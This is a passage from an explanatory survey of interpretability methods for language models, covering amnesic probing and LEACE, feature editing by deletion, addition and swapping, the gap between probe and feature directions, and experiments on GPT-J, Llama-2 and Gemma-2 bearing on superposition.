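For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates, A and B, and the model uses only B. The data contains four kinds of hidden state: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). A researcher wants to delete A, so she trains a classifier to predict its sign. Amnesic probing uses classifiers trained to have the widest possible gap on either side of the boundary. A boundary based on A alone leaves a gap of 1, but one based on A + B leaves a gap of 1.41, so the trained classifier uses A + B.

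Deleting that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2). The first state no longer contains B, but the second still contains A, so the next classifier finds A − B. Deleting this direction as well turns every hidden state into (0, 0). The model's predictions become far less accurate, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model used A.

Kumar and colleagues say amnesic probing has this flaw. As a partial safeguard, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored most of the accuracy for every property except grammatical relations. But retraining alone raised accuracy by three or four points, so the recovery doesn't prove that the deletion removed only the intended property.

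*LEACE* (2023) introduced a deletion method, also called LEACE, that removes fewer directions. For a yes-or-no property, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, it removes at most one direction and changes the hidden states as little as possible. Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions for phrase starts and 22 for phrase ends, which are also yes-or-no properties. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes replacing the repeated deletions with LEACE. LEACE gives positives and negatives the same average hidden state, but a linear score may still rank them better than chance, so an AUC above 0.5 afterward doesn't mean that the method failed.

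*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit on *completeness*, how fully it changes the target property, and *selectivity*, how little it changes anything else. Edits that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. The paper combines the two scores using their harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall, so an edit that does nothing gets a low score despite its perfect selectivity.

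### Deleting, adding and swapping

A researcher can edit a feature in three ways. Let h be the hidden state and v a direction of length 1.

- **Delete:** replace h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the score along v to zero.
- **Add:** replace h with h + sv, where s is the strength of the push.
- **Swap:** replace h with h + (v·g − v·h)v, where g is the hidden state from another input. This gives h the score that g has along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

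She then runs the remaining layers on the edited state and compares the output with the original. If a model uses a feature for "social security", deleting it at "security" might make "number" or "benefits" less likely as the next word. Replacing the feature's score at "security" in "national security" with its score from "social security" might make those words more likely.

Swapping uses a score from real text, whereas a large addition can create a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces. For every edit, researchers also need to test an equally large change in a random direction, try the same edit where the feature is absent, and measure the effect on unrelated predictions.

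Even a well-chosen edit can fail to show that the model uses a feature. The model may hold a second copy of the information in another direction, or small changes may not affect later layers.

### Editing one direction among more than d

To change one probe's score without changing the others, a researcher needs an edit to the hidden state that is at right angles to the weight vectors of all the other probes. Such an edit always exists if there are at most d probes, where d is the hidden state's dimension, and their weight vectors are linearly independent. If the other probes include d linearly independent weight vectors, only the zero vector is at right angles to them all, so every nonzero edit changes at least one other score.

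If feature directions are random, deleting one feature changes each other feature's score only slightly. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 0.036, so deleting a feature of strength 1 shifts another feature's score by about that much. This is small compared with the noise of 0.20 that interference from 30 active features already adds. But the deletion shifts all the scores at once, and with 50,000 features, the squares of the unintended shifts add up to about 65 times the square of the intended one. A later layer that combines many features may respond to the total.

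Related features can overlap much more. If the direction for "social security" overlaps with the one for "security" by 0.5, deleting the phrase's direction also removes half of the word's score. A change in the output could then be due to the word rather than the phrase.

Deletion also alters hidden states that don't contain the feature. Interference usually gives those states a nonzero score along the feature's direction, and deletion sets that score to zero. A researcher with 1,000 bigram probes also can't delete all of their directions to see how much the bigrams matter together, because deleting 768 independent directions from GPT-2 Small removes the entire hidden state. She has to test the features one at a time, or subtract only those present at each position.

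### First letters in GPT-J

An experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 4,096-dimensional token embeddings, shows that a deletion can be hard to interpret. GPT-J can often say which letter a word begins with, although it receives each token as a single unit, not a string of letters. The researchers trained 26 linear probes on the embeddings, one for each first letter. Choosing the letter whose probe direction best matched the embedding gave the right answer for 98.7% of tokens. GPT-J itself, given two examples in the prompt, was right for 96.7%.

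After the probe direction for a token's first letter was deleted from its embedding, GPT-J still named the correct letter 94.5% of the time, which might suggest that the model doesn't use that direction.

However, the model may still be able to detect a letter whose score is zero. A typical embedding points slightly toward the direction for its token's first letter and slightly away from the other 25. After the deletion, the correct letter's score was zero, but for about three quarters of tokens this was still the highest of the 26 scores. If GPT-J compares the scores, it would still get those tokens right.

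The researchers therefore subtracted the component twice, which reverses its sign, and GPT-J then answered wrongly for 25% of tokens. In 91% of these errors, it named another letter of the word, most often the second. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Subtracting about five times the component was typically enough to change the answer, though for a few tokens even 29 times was not enough.

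The edits were also fairly selective. For "hatred", GPT-J switched its answer from H to A when the researchers subtracted the component twice, but it still defined the word correctly when they subtracted it ten times. Subtracting it 100 times generally made definitions meaningless, as did large enough changes in random directions.

Adding the direction for a randomly chosen letter also worked. GPT-J gave that letter as the first one in 94% of 300 trials, and in 98% after the researchers corrected for differences in the lengths of the probe vectors. Doubling the amount added raised the rate to nearly 100%, but many definitions stopped making sense.

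GPT-J's answers therefore depend on something close to these directions, but the probes don't fully describe how it finds the first letter. As the researchers subtracted more, identifying the letter by the best-matching probe failed much sooner than GPT-J did, so the model probably has other sources of the same information. Overlap also caused few problems in this experiment, because there were only 26 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

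### The probe's direction and the feature's direction

The direction that best detects a feature usually differs from the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state. Take the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", and suppose their directions are

cat = (1, 0), happy = (0.6, 0.8).

If the strength of "happy" varies a lot and there is little other noise, logistic regression will find a "cat" probe whose output doesn't depend on "happy". Its direction is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to "happy" and 37° from "cat".

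This is a good probe but a bad direction for edits. Adding it to a hidden state is the same as adding 1.25 of "cat" and subtracting 0.75 of "happy". Deleting it from a hidden state that contains only "cat" leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 of "happy", so an edit meant to remove "cat" replaces it with "happy".

The *difference of class means* is the average hidden state with a feature minus the average without it. If the feature is "cat" and "happy" is equally common in both groups, "happy" cancels out and the difference is exactly the "cat" direction. This direction makes a worse probe, because it picks up interference from "happy", but it is a better direction to add to the hidden state. When features tend to occur together, the difference includes part of the other feature. If half of the cat passages are happy and only a tenth of the others are, the difference is "cat" plus 0.4 times "happy".

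Deleting "cat" cleanly requires both the probe direction and the "cat" direction. The researcher uses the probe to measure how much "cat" is present, then subtracts that amount along the "cat" direction. "Cat" alone becomes zero, "happy" alone doesn't change, and the two together become "happy". LEACE does this for a yes-or-no property, using the best least-squares probe for the measurement and the difference of class means as the direction for the subtraction.

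For bigrams, the difference of means has another problem. In an additive code, the average hidden state at "social security" differs from the average elsewhere by the vectors for "social" and "security". Deleting this difference will probably change the output even if the model has no feature for the pair, because the model uses the two tokens. A researcher could cancel the token vectors by calculating the Google DeepMind team's non-linear excess for whole hidden states instead of single neurons. Editing along the resulting direction would test whether the model uses a signal specific to the pair.

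### An accurate probe that changes nothing

The two directions can be nearly perpendicular. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. They took pairs of people born in the 20th century, swapped their scores along the probe's direction, and had the model complete "was born in 19". If the model uses that direction, its answer should move toward the other person's decade.

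| Direction | Variance in birth years left unexplained | Typical error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Least squares with a penalty on large weights | 25% | 2.7 decades |
| Fitted to make the swap work | 69% | 2.5 decades |

Swaps using the most accurate probe left the error at 3.7 decades, the same as with no swap. The probe's direction was 85° from the one that Emneby and colleagues had fitted directly to the effects of swaps. With the penalty, the angle was 26°.

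Least squares sets the weight along each independent direction of variation to

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, directions in which the hidden states hardly vary can get huge weights. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 8,000 examples, as in this experiment. A useless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 will typically get a weight of about 1.1 by chance. A useful direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets only 0.25. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best, the useless weight falls to about 0.0001 and the useful one only to 0.19.

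Testing on new examples would have revealed the problem with the unpenalized Llama probe, whose unexplained variance rose from 5% to 38% on them. But in a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalized one on new data. Swaps and additions along its direction still had almost no effect. Accuracy on new text therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe's direction is suitable for edits.

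Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on swaps, using the same data they report, which somewhat favors the penalized probe. Their derivation covers probes that predict numbers, but most probes, including those for bigrams, make yes-or-no predictions.

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the individual features it reads may not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder units. Of the 100 units that best matched the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer of "True" or "False" was most sensitive, though chance would give fewer than one. In repeated runs, deleting the shared units changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of units that only the probe relied on and 1% for random units. The comparison with probe-only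 units favors the shared units, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared units partly for their influence on the answer, but deleting probe-only units still changed more answers than deleting random units did.

### Do later layers treat feature directions differently?

If a model computes with more features than it has dimensions, later layers have to respond to real features while suppressing interference. Those layers should therefore be more sensitive to a change to the hidden state along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several. In July 2026, researchers tested this prediction, which they call *feature-specific error correction*.

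The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of short passages after an early layer, usually layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They rotated it gradually toward a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured how far this moved the hidden state near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. They recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of them.

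Let x and y be the parts of a push that lie along the two directions, each measured in units of the push that reaches the threshold on its own. The researchers fitted the curve

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

to the mixtures that just reached the threshold. If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and an even mixture needs the same total push as either direction alone. If p is larger, the curve bulges toward a square, and the mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. With p = 2, the model cannot favor more than d feature directions over the mixtures between them, so computation in superposition should produce a value above 2.

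The experiments used three kinds of candidate features. The first were contrastive directions, which are average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second came from MELBO, a method that searches without labels for directions with a large effect on later layers. The third came from sparse autoencoder units.

| Directions | Mean exponent p | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
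|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random hidden states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and texts. Rotating the contrastive directions toward random ones brought the exponent back to 2. The comparison with random differences is especially useful because those directions also come from subtracting real hidden states and differ from the contrastive ones only in lacking a shared meaning.

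However, the effect is small, because an even mixture of contrastive directions needs a push only 6% larger. The researchers expect true features to have higher exponents than their approximate directions, and this was the case in a small network with known features. The result for MELBO is weak because its confidence interval almost reaches 2.

The researchers had hoped to discover new features by searching for directions with high exponents. Early searches returned directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so they regard a high exponent as necessary but not sufficient. They also note that something other than error correction may cause the insensitivity to small pushes. The experiment used 33 contrastive directions, far fewer than Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, so it can't show that the model favors more than d directions. It is still the first evidence from full-sized language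 models for something that computation in superposition requires.

### Connections that help, do nothing or do harm

Inspecting the weights to see whether a later part of the model reads a feature's direction is an alternative to editing hidden states, but superposition makes it unreliable too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They calculated the strength of every direct connection between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million of these connections, so training can't have set each one independently.

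In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse. It has very little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues therefore measured each connection's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the output probabilities on average, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the prediction error rises without it. In a random sample of connections, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the others were slightly harmful, although some of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

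A connection's effectiveness was a much better guide to its importance than its size, which was a poor guide. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's prediction error of about 3.3 nats by only 0.01 nats. The most effective connections were all helpful and at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Connections in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

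A strong connection from a bigram feature to a plausible next word is not enough to show that the model uses the feature. This also limits searches that use only the weights, such as the one for known bigrams in GPT-2 Small. Removing the connection and measuring the change in prediction error is a better test, but it takes a lot of computation even in a model this small.

The remaining connections were still too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 99% of the total helpfulness would take 13.6% of the connections, or about 45 million. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a simpler picture.

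### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that there may be no single correct list of features. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions. Each dimension corresponds to an attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length, and each animal's direction is a combination of these attributes. Some parts of the model read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Other parts read the "size" direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

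Linear probes can read all 1,050 features when few animals are present at once, and the model uses all of them. The animal features alone add up to the hidden state, and so do the attribute features, so adding both sets gives twice the hidden state. Halving every feature's strength corrects the total, but then the strengths no longer match the values the model reads. A sparse autoencoder, which describes the hidden state as a sum of features, could not give the right values for both sets.

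Several commenters objected that only the attributes are basic. In this model, an elephant is just a collection of attributes. The model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes, and it couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes. One commenter added that if the model later learned a new attribute, such as an animal's score in Scrabble, new circuits might detect a slightly different "elephant" than the old ones.

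Bushnaq accepts that animals in this example have no identity apart from their attributes, but argues that describing the model only in terms of attributes would make it much harder to understand. A simple circuit that retrieves a fact about elephants would appear as 50 separate connections. The neurons also determine everything else in the model, but treating them as basic wouldn't explain it either. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant". The two directions typically overlap by only about 1/√50, or 0.14, so circuits can still read both.

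He also offers a version that avoids the objection about identity, in which the model gets 50 more dimensions and each animal has its own random direction in them. Animals are then more than their attributes, but he expects any single list of features would still make some circuits look needlessly complicated. As for the Scrabble example, further training can shift a feature's direction in an ordinary model too.

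The example is hypothetical, but researchers could test for this arrangement in a real model by adding the "elephant" and "large" directions separately. A circuit for facts about elephants should respond strongly to "elephant" and only weakly to "large", while a circuit for size should do the opposite. If both patterns appeared, the model would be using the two as separate features, even though "elephant" is a combination that includes "large". Deleting "elephant" would be a poor test, because in the 50-dimensional version it also removes all of the elephant's attributes.
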